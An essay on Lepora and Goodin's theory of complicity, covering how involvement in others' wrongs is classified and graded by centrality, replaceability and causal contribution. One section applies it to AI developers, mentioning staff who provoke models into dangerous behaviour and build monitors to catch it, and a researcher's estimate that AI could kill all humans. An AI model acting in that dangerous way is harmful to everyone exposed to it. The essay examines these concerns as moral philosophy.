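# Grading complicity by centrality, proximity, reversibility and shared purpose, with a test on AI developers

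## What complicity is and why its degrees matter

Complicity is involvement in a wrong that someone else commits. Courts use the idea to decide who besides the criminal deserves punishment, and in ordinary speech people apply the word to almost anyone who had dealings with a wrongdoer. *On Complicity and Compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2013) distinguishes the ways of being involved and offers a method for grading them. Chiara Lepora is a doctor who has worked across Africa and the Middle East for Médecins Sans Frontières (Doctors Without Borders), and Robert Goodin is a political philosopher. The book begins with an incident from Lepora's work.

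Lepora had just finished a medical information session in a very poor country at war, in an area where rape was a military strategy. A young soldier asked her whether he should use condoms when he raped, and she answered yes.

Lepora had little doubt that, medically, he should use condoms all the time, and even less doubt that he should not rape anyone. But neither conviction settled how to answer the question he had asked. The reason to say yes was that a woman he raped with a condom would at least run less risk of an infection or an unwanted pregnancy. But a yes was also a doctor's advice on how to carry out a rape, and Lepora wondered whether it made her complicit in what he did next. She could have lied about how well condoms work, hoping to deter him, but if the lie failed, his victims would suffer the rape and face the added risks too. Or she could have said nothing, though it is hard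 to see whom that would have helped, and she was not sure it would have been any better even for herself.

Aid workers meet the same problem on a larger scale when the people who need help live under the control of people doing terrible things. They can stay away and leave people without help, or they can deal with the wrongdoers and perhaps make the wrongdoing easier. In *Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin's "On Complicity & Compromise"*, a short piece on the book's origins, Goodin (2013) recalls that Lepora took time off to look for a framework that would show "how much was too much". No such framework existed, and most academic work on complicity came from lawyers, whose standard case is one criminal helping another towards something they both want. Lepora needed an account of decent people who knowingly further a purpose they do not share because they have no other way to pursue a good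 one.

### A contribution to someone else's wrong

Lepora and Goodin define a complicit act as one that "potentially contributes to the wrongdoing of others in some causal way". Someone who commits the wrong, alone or as a full partner, goes beyond complicity and does something worse, other things being equal. In a later summary of their book, *On complicity and compromise: a précis*, Lepora and Goodin (2017) suggest that pardoning a wrong wholly in the past may fall short of complicity, because the pardon can no longer help cause it.

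The word "potentially" makes the definition much broader. Lepora and Goodin judge an act by what the agent could reasonably have expected at the time, not by what happened afterwards. Someone who supplies a gun for a murder is therefore complicit even if the would-be killer loses his nerve and never fires it. Unlike much legal thinking, the definition also doesn't require the helper to want the wrong to happen.

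Lepora's yes is a harder case for this definition than it first looks. If the soldier would have raped regardless of what she told him, her advice affected how much harm his victims suffered but not whether he raped them. But if fear of disease had been holding him back, at least sometimes, a doctor's assurance that condoms work might have removed his only restraint. Lepora could not know which was true. Since a possible contribution is enough, she had some reason to worry about complicity, and that worry depends more on a factual guess about him than on her own motives.

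Lepora and Goodin take their basic vocabulary from the law. They call the wrong to which others may contribute the *principal wrongdoing*, and whoever commits it a principal. Anyone else involved, from active helpers to people who merely look away, is a *secondary agent*. In Lepora's story, the principal wrongdoing is rape, the soldier is the principal, and Lepora herself is the secondary agent.

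*Pro tanto* is Latin for "to that extent", and *pro tanto blame* is the blame that a contribution earns when considered alone, before weighing any good it does. A large enough benefit can justify the contribution, but the pro tanto blame remains.

Some people would object that a person who helps a wrongdoer only to do good, and who hates the wrong, has done nothing wrong. Lepora and Goodin reply that the helper knows what the wrongdoer intends, so the wrongdoer's purpose taints the help even though the helper does not share it. They think it more honest to admit to contributing to a wrong and then defend the contribution. It is awkward to speak of blame when the act turns out to be right, since we do not usually blame people for doing the right thing. The idea is easier to accept in another phrase of theirs, that the complicit person has "a case to answer", because that person may have a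 perfectly good answer.

### Four questions, in order

To find that an act is complicit is only to begin assessing it. Lepora and Goodin go through four questions:

1. Is the act a case of complicity at all?
2. Is the agent morally responsible for the contribution?
3. How bad was the complicity, and how much blame does it deserve?
4. Was it nonetheless the right thing to do, on balance?

The definition above deals with the first. Responsibility then depends on whether the agent acted voluntarily and on what they could and should have known at the time. Reagle's summary of the framework, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives the example of a bank teller who opens the vault because a robber is pointing a gun at her. She has contributed to the robbery, and in that sense she is complicit, but she bears no blame. Lepora had no gun pointed at her, and she could not plead ignorance because the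 soldier had told her what he intended.

The book does not fully separate these first two questions. Its definition of complicity mentions only causal contribution, yet Lepora and Goodin also place people who could not have known about their contribution at the far end of the scale, alongside people who made none. So it is a little unclear whether an innocent dupe is complicit but blameless, or not complicit at all. The ambiguity matters little, since the dupe escapes blame either way, but two careful readers could disagree about whether to call the same person "complicit".

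The amount of blame depends, among other things, on how bad the principal wrongdoing was and how much the agent contributed to it. These can vary independently. A clerk might make a trivial contribution to a massacre and a locksmith an indispensable one to a burglary, and we would need to know both facts about each to judge who deserved more blame. *The Tortured Patient* (Lepora and Millum, 2011), an earlier paper on doctors and torture, illustrates degrees of contribution with an arms dealer who sells to terrorists. The more weapons he sells them, the more complicit he is in what they do with them. Lepora's yes was at most a slight contribution to a very grave wrong.

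Whether a complicit act was right on balance depends on what else the agent could have done. Lepora and Millum illustrate this with Oskar Schindler, a German businessman and member of military intelligence who acquired a bankrupt Polish factory after the invasion of 1939. He cultivated friends in the army and the SS, and his factories supplied the German war effort. The same connections let him hire and keep Jewish workers, and he saved more than 1,200 people from deportation and death. Lepora and Millum have no doubt that he was complicit with the Nazi regime. They also think he would have been mistaken to refuse, because he would have lost the power to protect his workers.

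Lepora could say yes, lie or keep quiet, and she had to choose without knowing whether her answer could stop the soldier. If nothing she said could have stopped him, saying yes was clearly the best of the three and probably not complicity at all. If fear of infection might have stopped him, saying yes was potentially complicit, and lying looks like a better option.

So establishing that someone is complicit doesn't settle whether they have a case to answer or whether they acted rightly. The teller is complicit and blameless. Schindler was complicit and had a case to answer, but he was right to do what he did. An arms dealer who sells to terrorists for the money is also complicit, and has no such defence. Lepora and Goodin point out that an act that contributes nothing to anyone else's wrong may still be blameworthy in itself, though not as complicity.

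This is a deliberately low bar for complicity. Slim (2013), who works on humanitarian ethics, explains in a review that shares the book's title, *On Complicity and Compromise*, that the low bar is meant to help people recognise early that they have a case to answer, so that they think about what they are doing while they can still easily stop. Slim expects some readers to find the approach too liberal or too consequentialist, meaning too ready to let good results excuse association with wrongdoers. Someone who believes that no decent person should have any dealings with a particular regime will not be satisfied that the dealings were complicit but justified.

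A low bar also makes the accusation less informative, because if any knowing contribution counts, a great many people are complicit in a great many things. Lepora and Goodin's low bar is workable only because they go on to grade the contributions that meet it. In one of their examples, two scientists work on a nuclear bomb. One helps draw up the plan for building it, and the other does a technical job to someone else's specification, purely for the pay. Lepora and Goodin rightly count both as complicit in the production of weapons of mass destruction, but anybody deciding how to judge the two scientists, or whether to take the second one's job, would want to know a good deal more.

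### The case of AI developers

Some people believe that the companies building the most capable AI systems are exposing everyone else to a risk of catastrophe, and several of them work at those companies. Jacob Coxon, who had researched how to train AI models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who was still leading alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend), publicly agreed and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, explains taking a job at the company because working there might be the best available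 way to help, while holding that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on every living person. This problem is close to Lepora's. Others reject the premise. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story that the industry has imposed. Whether building these systems is wrong remains in dispute, and nobody can be complicit in it unless it is.

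Suppose, though, that it is a wrong. Four groups of people then need to justify their part in it. Capabilities researchers try to make models more able by experimenting with changes to their design, data or training, and they use whatever works in the next large model. Safety staff align, test, monitor or restrict the models. One of them might try to provoke a model into dangerous behaviour and then build software to catch it, while Carlsmith's job was to help write the description of how Anthropic's model, Claude, should behave. Infrastructure engineers build and run the computing systems on which the company trains its models and serves them to customers. Investors put in money and later decide whether to put in more or sell. The groups overlap, since many employees own part of the company they work for; Carlsmith planned to accept Anthropic shares despite the conflict of interest. Provided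 that they know what they are contributing to, "complicit" could describe nearly all of these people, including a tester who delays a release and a fund manager who has never met the staff, so calling them complicit doesn't settle whether any of them should stop.

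## Joint wrongdoers, contributors and non-contributors

Before grading someone's contribution to a wrong, we have to check that there was one. Lepora and Goodin's way of sorting the people involved comes down to two questions about each person's act:

1. Is the act part of the wrong itself? If it is, the person is a *co-principal*.
2. If it isn't, could it help to cause the wrong? If it could, the person is a *contributor*. If it could not, the person is a *non-contributor*.

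An act is part of a wrong, or constitutes it, when the wrong consists of that act, alone or together with other acts. Stabbing a man to death is part of murdering him. Selling the killer the knife helps to bring the murder about but is not part of it. This distinction determines what each person is responsible for. Lepora and Goodin hold every co-principal responsible for the whole wrong, just as each business partner is liable for all of the firm's debts. A contributor is responsible only for a contribution, which may be large or small.

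Philosophers disagree about whether "could" is enough in the causal question. In *Complicity and Causality*, the legal philosopher John Gardner (2007) argues that people are complicit only if their help actually contributes to the wrong. On this view, if someone posts tools to a burglar and the parcel never arrives, the sender has only tried to be complicit, just as someone who shoots and misses has only tried to commit murder. Lepora and Goodin would still call the sender complicit, and their rule is more useful to somebody deciding whether to post the parcel.

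Other critics think that complicity needs no causal contribution. In *Moore on Complicity and Causality*, a reply to the legal theorist Michael Moore, Gardner reports Moore's view that many of the wrongs accomplices commit are not causal. Ordinary usage partly supports Moore. Many people would call a man complicit if he sat silent while a colleague harassed somebody, even if nothing he said would have made any difference. Lepora and Goodin could call his silence cowardly, but not complicit. This weakens their account less than it may seem, since it is rarely certain that speaking up would have changed nothing.

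### The labels inside each class

Lepora and Goodin distinguish ten ways of being involved in a wrong, and people use many of the names for them interchangeably. In outline, and with some help from Reagle's summary, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, they are:

| Class | Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-principals | Full joint wrongdoing | Making the same plan and doing the same thing | Two brothers plan to beat up a neighbour, and both hit him |
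| | Co-operation | Sharing a plan but doing different parts of it | One brother holds the neighbour down while the other hits him |
| | Conspiracy | Making a wrongful plan together | Three officers work out how to overthrow the government |
| | Collusion | Joining in a wrong planned in secret | Two rival builders secretly agree to rig their bids, and do so |
| Contributors | Collaboration | Following the wrongdoers' plan without committing the wrong | A clerk in an occupied town lists the people whom the occupiers want to deport |
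| | Complicity simpliciter | Contributing knowingly in a way that no other label fits | A shopkeeper sells petrol to a man who has said he will burn down a house |
| Non-contributors, unless they encourage or sustain the wrong | Connivance | Tacitly allowing or overlooking a wrong | A neighbour hears a beating and turns up the radio |
| | Condoning | Forgiving a wrong | A friend tells an embezzler to think no more about it |
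| | Consorting | Keeping company with a wrongdoer | A businessman goes on playing golf with a known fraudster |
| | Contiguity | Being physically close to a wrongdoer | A lodger rents the room above a drug dealer's |

Conspiracy and collusion are less tidy categories than they look in a table. Lepora and Goodin say that conspirators' planning constitutes the plan behind a wrong, which is not quite the same as constituting the wrong. The three officers are co-principals in plotting a coup even if it never starts, but they become co-principals in the coup only by taking part in it. For collusion, Lepora and Goodin allow in their general account that a colluder may only follow a plan, but when discussing the Rwandan refugee camps they describe colluders as helping, at least implicitly, to make it.

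Lepora and Goodin are less clear about collaboration. Their general account leaves room for collaborators who go along with a plan grudgingly. But they conclude that aid organisations did not collaborate with the militias in the camps, partly because they can't imagine the organisations "willingly complying" with a plan to abuse civilians. So it is unclear whether a collaborator can be reluctant. Someone who doesn't count as a collaborator can still fall under complicity simpliciter, a catch-all that Lepora and Goodin warn is not necessarily a milder charge.

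Reynolds (2016), in *Complicity as Political Rhetoric*, doubts that anyone can give these words exact meanings. Reynolds argues that we explain "complicity" with words that are just as hard to define, such as "collusion" and "connivance", and that its real use is to persuade. On this view, people can apply it to a colleague who joins in with bullying, one who watches, or one who merely fails to support the victim, and whether it applies depends on how convincing the accuser's story is. This seems right as a description of political argument. It is less damaging to Lepora and Goodin than it sounds, because they can stipulate what they mean by each word, and most of their disputes over labels leave a person in the same class. We can ask whether a bystander's silence might have encouraged a bully without first agreeing on what to call it.

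### When looking away becomes a contribution

Connivance, condoning, consorting and contiguity are the labels that most often change class. Reagle gives the example of criminals who commit another crime because they know that a witness won't report them. The witness's connivance has helped to cause the second crime. Lepora and Goodin point out that condoning a wrong today may help to sustain a practice and so contribute to tomorrow's wrong. A respectable golf partner might help a fraudster to find new victims, and a lodger's innocent comings and goings might give a drug dealer cover. Either is complicit if they know or should know this.

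Without such an effect, these connections may not even be faults. Scarre (2014), in *Virtuous condonation*, argues that condoning a bad act is sometimes a virtue, because it can express mercy, tolerance of human weakness or respect for other people's autonomy. This is easy to accept when a wife overlooks one drunken insult from her husband. If he insults her sister every Christmas because he knows that his wife will let it pass, she may still be right to overlook it, but she now needs to justify doing so.

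A single ranking, with co-principals at the top, followed by accomplices, contributors and, at the bottom, connivers, is wrong about both accomplices and connivers.

Lepora and Goodin use "accomplice" when they discuss the criminal law, not as one of their own labels. They apply it, for instance, to criminals' "direct partners in crime", and use it when they recount how the drafters of an American model criminal code debated whether an accomplice must want the crime to happen or need only know about it. French (2016), in *Complicity*, explains that in many jurisdictions complicity is a way of being liable for somebody else's crime, typically as an accomplice, rather than a separate crime. A criminal law textbook, CALI's *Group Criminality*, gives the example of Huey, who knows that Louie is preparing to rob a bank and offers him a gun. Louie takes it and robs the bank, and prosecutors could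 charge Huey with robbery too.

Lepora and Goodin would call Huey a contributor. But they would count some of the robbers' "direct partners" as co-principals, and the law might call those people accomplices as well. A separate level for accomplices, between co-principals and contributors, would therefore include only people who already belong to one of those two groups.

An earlier paper may have caused some of the confusion about connivers. The abstract of *Grading complicity in Rwandan refugee camps* (Lepora and Goodin, 2011) distinguishes co-operation, collaboration and collusion from connivance and condoning, but treats all five as forms of complicity. It does not mention accomplices. In the later book, co-operation and collusion are worse than complicity, and connivance may fall short of it. But even in the book, connivance does not always rank lowest. A police chief who ignores a protection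 racket for years may do far more to keep it going than a collaborator who once carried a message for it.

Slim's review of the book also divides its labels into three categories. Reagle arrives at four groups, but differently from the ladder, by separating contributors who deserve blame from those who don't. This helps us decide whom to blame, but it mixes sorting acts with the later question of responsibility. Reagle also describes contributors as causally necessary to the harm, which is too strong, because Huey is a contributor even if Louie had another gun at home.

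### Sorting the people in a bank robbery

A gunman who threatens the staff of a bank and takes the money is a co-principal, because those acts constitute the robbery.

Reagle counts a getaway driver who waits outside and threatens nobody as a co-operating co-principal, because members of a gang take the plan as their own and each carry out a part of it. A taxi driver who is flagged down by the robbers, and guesses what they have done but drives them anyway, does much the same thing with a car, but only the gang's driver is doing a share of a joint job. Lepora and Goodin describe this as the difference between participating in a project from the inside and contributing to it from the outside. Someone who gives money to a Boy Scout at the door contributes to the troop's project without joining the troop. A country that lends ships to a nation at war can contribute to the war effort without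 joining the war, and may well affect the result more than any single sailor does.

Suppose one of the gang helped to plan the robbery but dropped out the night before. In Reagle's account, this person is a co-principal in the conspiracy and a contributor to the robbery, but not a co-principal in the robbery. The planning still contributes after the person drops out because the others are still using it.

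The teller who opens the vault at gunpoint is a contributor too, although she bears no blame. Her opening the vault is not part of robbing the bank, because the robbers force her to do it. Reagle calls her a collaborator, but complicity simpliciter may be the better label, given Lepora and Goodin's remark about willing compliance. Her case also shows that the classes don't measure the size of a contribution, since the robbers may have needed her more than they needed their driver.

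That leaves the guard who looks away, whom we can't classify from his outward behaviour alone. If he sees the robbery only when it is nearly over, and nothing he could do would affect it, he connives without contributing. If he could have pressed an alarm, his failure to press it may have helped the robbers succeed, so he is a contributor. He is also a contributor if the gang chose his shift because he is known to ignore trouble. If he agreed beforehand to face the wall in return for a share of the money, he has taken on a part in the plan and is probably a co-principal.

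### Dresden, and how to describe a wrong

In February 1945 hundreds of Allied planes bombed Dresden and started a firestorm that killed tens of thousands of people. A pilot might argue that the city would have burned just the same without him. Lepora and Goodin observe that such a claim is usually false in an ordinary raid, because each plane's bombs kill some people whom no other plane would have killed. A firestorm is a harder case because the fire grows out of all the bombs together, and one planeload fewer might not have changed who died.

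Lepora and Goodin answer by distinguishing the firestorm, an outcome that the pilots' acts together caused, from the firebombing, the wrongful act that those acts together constituted. A pilot who dropped incendiary bombs on Dresden therefore took part in the wrong itself, even if his own bombs made no difference to the firestorm.

This deals well with the pilot's excuse, but it doesn't fully explain why each pilot should answer for the whole raid. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, illustrates the difficulty with genocide, which seems to be a wrong beyond the sum of the individual murders. If no single participant is guilty of that larger wrong, it is unclear how to divide the blame for it. Lepora and Goodin's comparison with business partners only partly helps, because people usually choose to go into partnership. A volunteer pilot may have made a similar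 choice, but a conscript did not.

Lepora and Goodin also say, oddly, that an act which even partly constitutes a wrong is "definitely essential" to it. This can't mean that the wrong would not have happened without the act, because the Allies would still have firebombed Dresden with one plane fewer. At most, each pilot's act was essential to the raid happening exactly as it did.

A more serious weakness of the constitutive test is that its result depends on how we describe the wrong. For example, one crew in a bombing raid drops only flares to mark the target, a mechanic loads the bombs and a commander orders the raid. If the wrong is dropping incendiary bombs on a city, all three are contributors. If it is carrying out the raid, the flare crew and the commander look like co-principals, and perhaps the mechanic does too.

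Reagle's examples have this problem. In Reagle's account, consultants who customise and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people are co-principals. An engineer who helps to build an oppressive system because her employer threatens to sack her is a collaborator. It is hard to describe the wrong in a way that gives both results. If the wrong is tracking innocent people, the regime does that, and the consultants only make it possible. If the wrong is building the system, the engineer does that too. The threat to her job may reduce her blame, but her work is still part of the system.

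Lepora and Goodin's example of two nuclear scientists raises a similar doubt. If the wrong is producing the bomb, designing it looks like part of the wrong, but the scientists fit the class of contributors better if the wrong is using the bomb.

Gardner offers one way to limit these redescriptions. If a woman hires a hitman to kill her enemy, both of them commit the wrong of "acting with fatal consequences". But only the hitman commits the wrong of killing, because to kill someone is to cause a death other than by contributing to a killing by somebody else. Gardner thinks that many familiar wrongs, including torturing and enslaving, work like this, and borrows the word "nonproxyable" for actions that nobody can perform through another person. The woman did cause a death, but describing her act that way makes her a principal only in a different wrong.

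Gardner, however, draws the line differently from Lepora and Goodin. On Gardner's account, both principals and accomplices contribute causally, but accomplices do so through principals. That probably makes the getaway driver an accomplice, at least if robbery means taking property by force, since only the gunman uses force and takes the money. Reagle can count the driver as a co-principal only by treating the escape as part of the robbery. That is a natural way to talk about a bank robbery, but the constitutive test does not require it.

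Someone who contributes to one wrong may also be a principal in another. Gardner says that an arms dealer is responsible as a principal for his own deals, even if other dealers would have made them in his place. We can accept that and still deny that he is a principal in the killings his customers carry out. Calling him one would treat the sale as if it were as grave as the killings. If selling the weapons is wrong only because of what the buyers will do with them, we should also be careful not to blame him once for the deal and again in full for contributing to the deaths.

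So redescribing a wrong can turn a contributor into a co-principal, though often in a different and lesser wrong. The best protection is to choose, before classifying anyone, a description that captures what made the wrong so bad, and to use it for everyone involved. Some cases will still be difficult. It would be strange to say that the commander who ordered the raid on Dresden only helped with it, which is a good reason to count giving the order as part of the wrong. But we then have to explain why loading the bombs was not part of it too.

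## Centrality: how much the wrong depends on the contribution

If loading the bombs only contributed to the raid on Dresden, we still need to know how far the raid depended on the mechanic who loaded them. There may have been a dozen other mechanics on the base, or nobody else who knew the job. Lepora and Goodin call this kind of dependence *centrality*. They begin with a rougher idea, *essentiality*, and distinguish three sorts of act:

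- A *definitely essential* act is necessary in every way in which the wrong might happen. For example, a gang wants to empty a safe that nobody can force, and the only clerk who knows the combination tells them what it is.
- A *potentially essential* act is necessary in some of those ways but not in all of them. The gang also has a drill, which may or may not get through the door, so they may or may not need the combination.
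- A *necessarily inessential* act is necessary in none of them. The clerk's brother hears about the plan and silently wishes the gang luck.

Lepora and Goodin would class the brother as a non-contributor. Most outside contributions are potentially essential, but that category includes both contributions the wrongdoer will almost certainly need and ones that would matter only after a string of accidents. Lepora and Goodin use centrality to distinguish them.

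### How the ratio works

Suppose that a wrong might happen in N different ways, and that the act is necessary in M of them. Some ways are likelier than others, so Lepora and Goodin weight each by its probability. Centrality is then:

(total probability of the M ways) ÷ (total probability of all N ways)

A definitely essential act has a centrality of 1 and a necessarily inessential one has a centrality of 0. Everything else falls in between.

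Lepora and Goodin use a firing squad as one example of potentially essential acts. Four marksmen fire at once, and all four bullets hit the victim's heart. No single marksman made a difference, because the other three bullets would have killed the victim anyway. But any of them would have made a difference if the other guns had jammed.

Suppose that the fourth marksman's gun fires, that any one bullet is enough to kill, and that each of the other three guns jams independently with probability 0.1. Those three guns can fire or jam in eight combinations. The victim dies in all eight, so N is 8 and the total probability is 1. The fourth marksman is decisive only in the combination where all three other guns jam, so M is 1. That combination has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, so the fourth marksman's centrality is 0.001. Without weighting by probability, it would be one in eight.

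This is a very low centrality for someone who shot a man through the heart. The low figure matters little here, because the shot is part of the killing and Lepora and Goodin would count the marksman as a co-principal anyway. But contributors can score just as low. If four dealers each supplied one of the guns, each sale would also have a centrality of about 0.001. The four figures would add up to less than 0.004, even though the dealers together armed the whole squad and the victim was almost certain to die.

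### Judging by what people could foresee

The probabilities in the ratio are those that people could have estimated before the event. Lepora and Goodin use these because morality should guide our actions, and it can only do that in advance. They give the example of a back-up assassin, who will shoot if the first assassin's gun jams. Her part in the plot is potentially essential, and it remains so even if the first shot kills, because when she was deciding whether to take the job, she could not have known that she would not be needed.

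People are also responsible for what they should have known, so a dealer can't claim low centrality by assuming, without checking, that someone else would have made the sale.

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern devised a measure that starts from what actually happened, and it gives quite different results. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) discuss it in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*. We count the fewest other things that would have to change to make a person's act decisive, add one, and divide 1 by the total. If a candidate wins a committee vote by 11 to 0, five other members would have to switch sides before any one vote decided the result, so each voter gets 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, each vote for the winner is already decisive, so each of those voters gets 1. Lagnado and colleagues also apply the measure to a siege in London at which three police marksmen shot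 a barrister, and each wound was enough to kill him. Each marksman gets 1/3. Someone in a firing squad of four would get 1/4, compared with a centrality of 0.001.

The two measures differ so much because only centrality depends on how likely the guns are to jam. If better maintenance cut the chance of a jam to 0.01, the fourth marksman's centrality would fall to one in a million. It is hard to believe that cleaning the others' rifles could make him a thousand times less to blame. So centrality alone seems a poor guide to blame when several people each do enough to bring about a wrong.

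That doesn't make it a mistake to judge from foresight. Chockler and Halpern themselves define blame as the degree of responsibility that someone could expect to bear, given what they knew when they acted. Ordinary judgement seems to mix hindsight with foresight. Lagnado and colleagues propose, with some support from an experiment, that people consider both whether someone made a difference and how important they seemed beforehand.

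### The rifle supplier and the rival

The ratio depends on when an act counts as necessary, and there are two ways to understand this. Suppose a dealer sells an assassin a rifle, knowing what it is for. If the dealer had refused, a rival would have supplied one with probability 0.9. For simplicity, assume the assassin is certain to succeed with a rifle and certain to give up without one.

On the "would it have happened anyway" reading, the sale is necessary only if the killing would not have happened without it. That is true only where the rival would have let the assassin down, so the sale's centrality is 0.1. On the "route taken" reading, the sale is necessary if the killing could not have happened by the same route without it. The assassin used the rifle this dealer sold, so the sale's centrality is 1.

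*Replaceability* is the probability that someone else would have supplied the same contribution. It is 0.9 for the rifle, and it matters only on the "would it have happened anyway" reading. The table shows how much the readings can differ. Its last two rows concern an assassin who carries a main rifle, which jams with probability 0.1, and a reserve that never jams.

| Contribution | "Would it have happened anyway" | "Route taken" |
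|---|---|---|
| A rifle that nobody else would have sold | 1 | 1 |
| A rifle that a rival would have sold with probability 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| A rifle that a rival would certainly have sold | 0 | 1 |
| The main rifle of a pair | 0 | 0.9 |
| The reserve rifle of the pair | 0.1 | 0.1 |

All these figures assume that the dealer makes the sale. If we instead calculated them before knowing whether the dealer would agree, and put the chance at 50%, the second row's "route taken" figure would be 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.45), or about 0.53. A sale would then get a lower grade because the dealer had been unlikely to make it, which can't be right.

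Lepora and Goodin's wording leaves some room for the "route taken" reading, because they write of "paths" along which an act is essential, and a path sounds like a particular sequence of events. Reagle may understand them this way. His example of an essential contributor is someone who smuggles a sniper's rifle past security, and he doesn't ask whether another smuggler was available, though he may be assuming there wasn't one.

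Most of the evidence supports the "would it have happened anyway" reading. Lepora and Goodin explain that an act is potentially essential because, in some possible situation close to the actual one, the outcome would have been different if the person had acted differently. This concerns whether the wrong happens, not how. The firing squad example supports the same reading. A death from four bullets could not have happened in exactly that way without all four shots, so on the "route taken" reading each shot would have been definitely essential to it, and they would have had no reason to bring in jammed guns.

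Lepora and Goodin also take account of alternatives in other examples. In one, a wife drugs her husband so that she can meet her lover, and a doctor who knows this prescribes the pills for a large sum of money. They call the doctor clearly complicit, "supposing" that the wife could not have managed without the prescription. On the "route taken" reading, that supposition would be unnecessary. They also say that aid to the Rwandan refugee camps was potentially essential to the militias' abuses only if, on some scenario, the militias strictly needed what they diverted.

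So replaceability should lower a contributor's pro tanto blame on Lepora and Goodin's account, other things being equal. This makes sense for somebody deciding whether to sell the rifle, because refusing will probably not save the victim. It is less attractive for blaming somebody who has already sold it, because it implies that the more people would willingly arm an assassin, the less blame any of them deserves for doing it. It also implies that if the rival was certain to sell, the dealer's act was necessarily inessential, so the dealer was not complicit at all.

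The scores in the last two rows of the table are stranger. The assassin uses the main rifle nine times out of ten, but its supplier gets 0 because the reserve would have worked too, while the supplier of the reserve gets 0.1.

The criminal law seems to avoid this problem. On Dyson's (2022) account in *The Contribution of Complicity*, somebody who assists a crime must contribute to it significantly, but the help need not be necessary for the crime to succeed, so the dealer could not escape liability by pointing to the rival.

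In *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, Katz (2023) defends a similar view about shopping. Carla buys a dress from a large chain, knowing that enslaved children made it. The chain would keep stocking the dresses as long as ten thousand people bought them, and a million other people do. Katz argues that Carla contributes to the wrong even though her purchase makes no difference to it. Suppose a measure needs three votes to pass and gets four. No single vote was necessary, but it would be odd to conclude that none of them helped. Each vote belonged to a group of three that was enough to pass the measure and would have fallen short without it.

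The same test would count the dealer as a contributor even if a rival was certain to sell. Katz thinks Lepora and Goodin can reach this kind of result without the test, because Carla's purchase would matter in a possible situation not too far from the actual one. That seems optimistic, since more than 990,000 of the other customers would have to stay away before the chain needed her purchase. Katz accepts that Carla's contribution is tiny, and doubts that complicity can show that most such purchases are wrong, all things considered.

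So Katz's test identifies who contributed, but doesn't measure how much. The "route taken" reading has much the same limitation. The dealer scores 1, but so does the garage that sold petrol for the drive to the scene, if the assassin could not have made the trip without it. Neither reading is satisfactory by itself, and anyone who gives a figure for centrality should say which one they used.

### Whether causes come in degrees

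Some philosophers would object to any such scale, because they deny that one cause can be more of a cause than another. Sartorio, in *Causation Doesn’t Come in Degrees*, imagines cooking a dish with black beans and cilantro. The dish contains much more beans than cilantro, but red beans would have done just as well, whereas no other herb would give the right taste. The beans come closer to being sufficient for the dish and the cilantro comes closer to being necessary for it, and Sartorio can find no principled way to say which contributed more. She concludes that causes work together to produce an effect and only appear to contribute to different degrees. If she is right, we cannot argue that civilians are less liable to attack than soldiers on the grounds that they are less of a cause of an unjust war.

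The beans are like the dealer with a rival, since something else would probably have taken their place. If centrality depends on whether the result would have happened anyway, the cilantro is more central than the beans.

Demirtas (2023), in *Responsibility Internalism & Responsibility for AI*, replies that a conflict between two measures doesn't show that there is nothing to measure. Utilitarians and Kantians disagree about which acts are right, and hardly anyone concludes that rightness is an illusion. Demirtas also thinks we would lose too much by giving up degrees of causation. For example, it would be hard to make sense of asking which of two factories contributed more to a river's pollution when deciding who should pay. This is a good reason not to give up on degrees too quickly, but it doesn't tell us how to rank the beans and the cilantro.

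Alex Kaiserman takes a position in between. As Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) explain in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, Kaiserman holds that something either is or is not a cause, but that causes can contribute to different degrees. If Bob and Alice surround a tree together, it makes no sense to say that Alice surrounded it more than Bob did, but she may still have contributed more to surrounding it.

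Baron and colleagues side with Sartorio, but their argument does little to weaken Lepora and Goodin's account. They describe three bullies, X, Y and Z. Y and Z never bully anyone unless X goads them, and Z needs goading by at least one of the other two. We might blame X most because X was most necessary to the bullying, without claiming that X was more of a cause. Centrality also measures necessity, so Lepora and Goodin don't need to settle whether causation has degrees to use it.

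Baron and colleagues also argue that no single feature should be the sole measure of a contribution. They imagine that one author of their paper had the idea, another put in most of the hours on routine tasks, and a third wrote most of the words. If we measured their contributions by centrality, the author with the idea would get the most credit, and hours of work that anyone could have done might get very little. Lepora and Goodin can accept some of this, because centrality is only one of the dimensions they grade.

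In *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, Bernstein shows the same conflict with two cases. In both, two assassins who know nothing of each other shoot the same man, and he dies. In *Victim*, either bullet alone would have killed him. In *Hardy Victim*, the man is unusually tough and dies only because both bullets hit him.

If causing a death means doing the physical work, the assassins in *Victim* are more responsible, because each did all of it, while each assassin in *Hardy Victim* did only part. If causing a death means that the death depended on you, the assassins in *Hardy Victim* are more responsible, because either could have saved the man by not shooting, and neither assassin in *Victim* could have. Bernstein doesn't choose between these ideas of cause and thinks there are no clear rules for choosing.

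Lepora and Goodin have a simple reply because they insist that foresight matters. If the assassins had known all the facts, centrality on the "would it have happened anyway" reading would have been 0 in *Victim* and 1 in *Hardy Victim*, leaving aside misses and jams. But the assassins didn't know about each other or how tough the man was. If each reasonably expected to be the only killer, we should judge all four alike.

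Bernstein considers this answer and rejects it because it separates blame from what people actually caused. Bernstein holds that blame should be proportional to actual causal contribution, other things being equal, even though this makes blame partly a matter of luck. Demirtas defends degrees of causation but rejects this principle after testing it against six ways of measuring them. The assassins seem equally blameworthy, since they made the same choice on the same information, and it would be strange if how much we should blame them depended on medical facts about the victim.

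### The size of a contribution

Lepora and Goodin say that centrality depends on the magnitude of a contribution and the probability that it will be essential, but their ratio includes only the probability.

The size of a contribution is sometimes enough to judge its centrality, because a bigger contribution is more likely to be decisive. Bernstein describes Joe, whose rent is $800 and who has no ready cash. Two friends owe him $300 each and two others owe him $500 each. None of them pays, and Joe ends up homeless. Bernstein finds it natural to assign more responsibility to the friends who owed $500.

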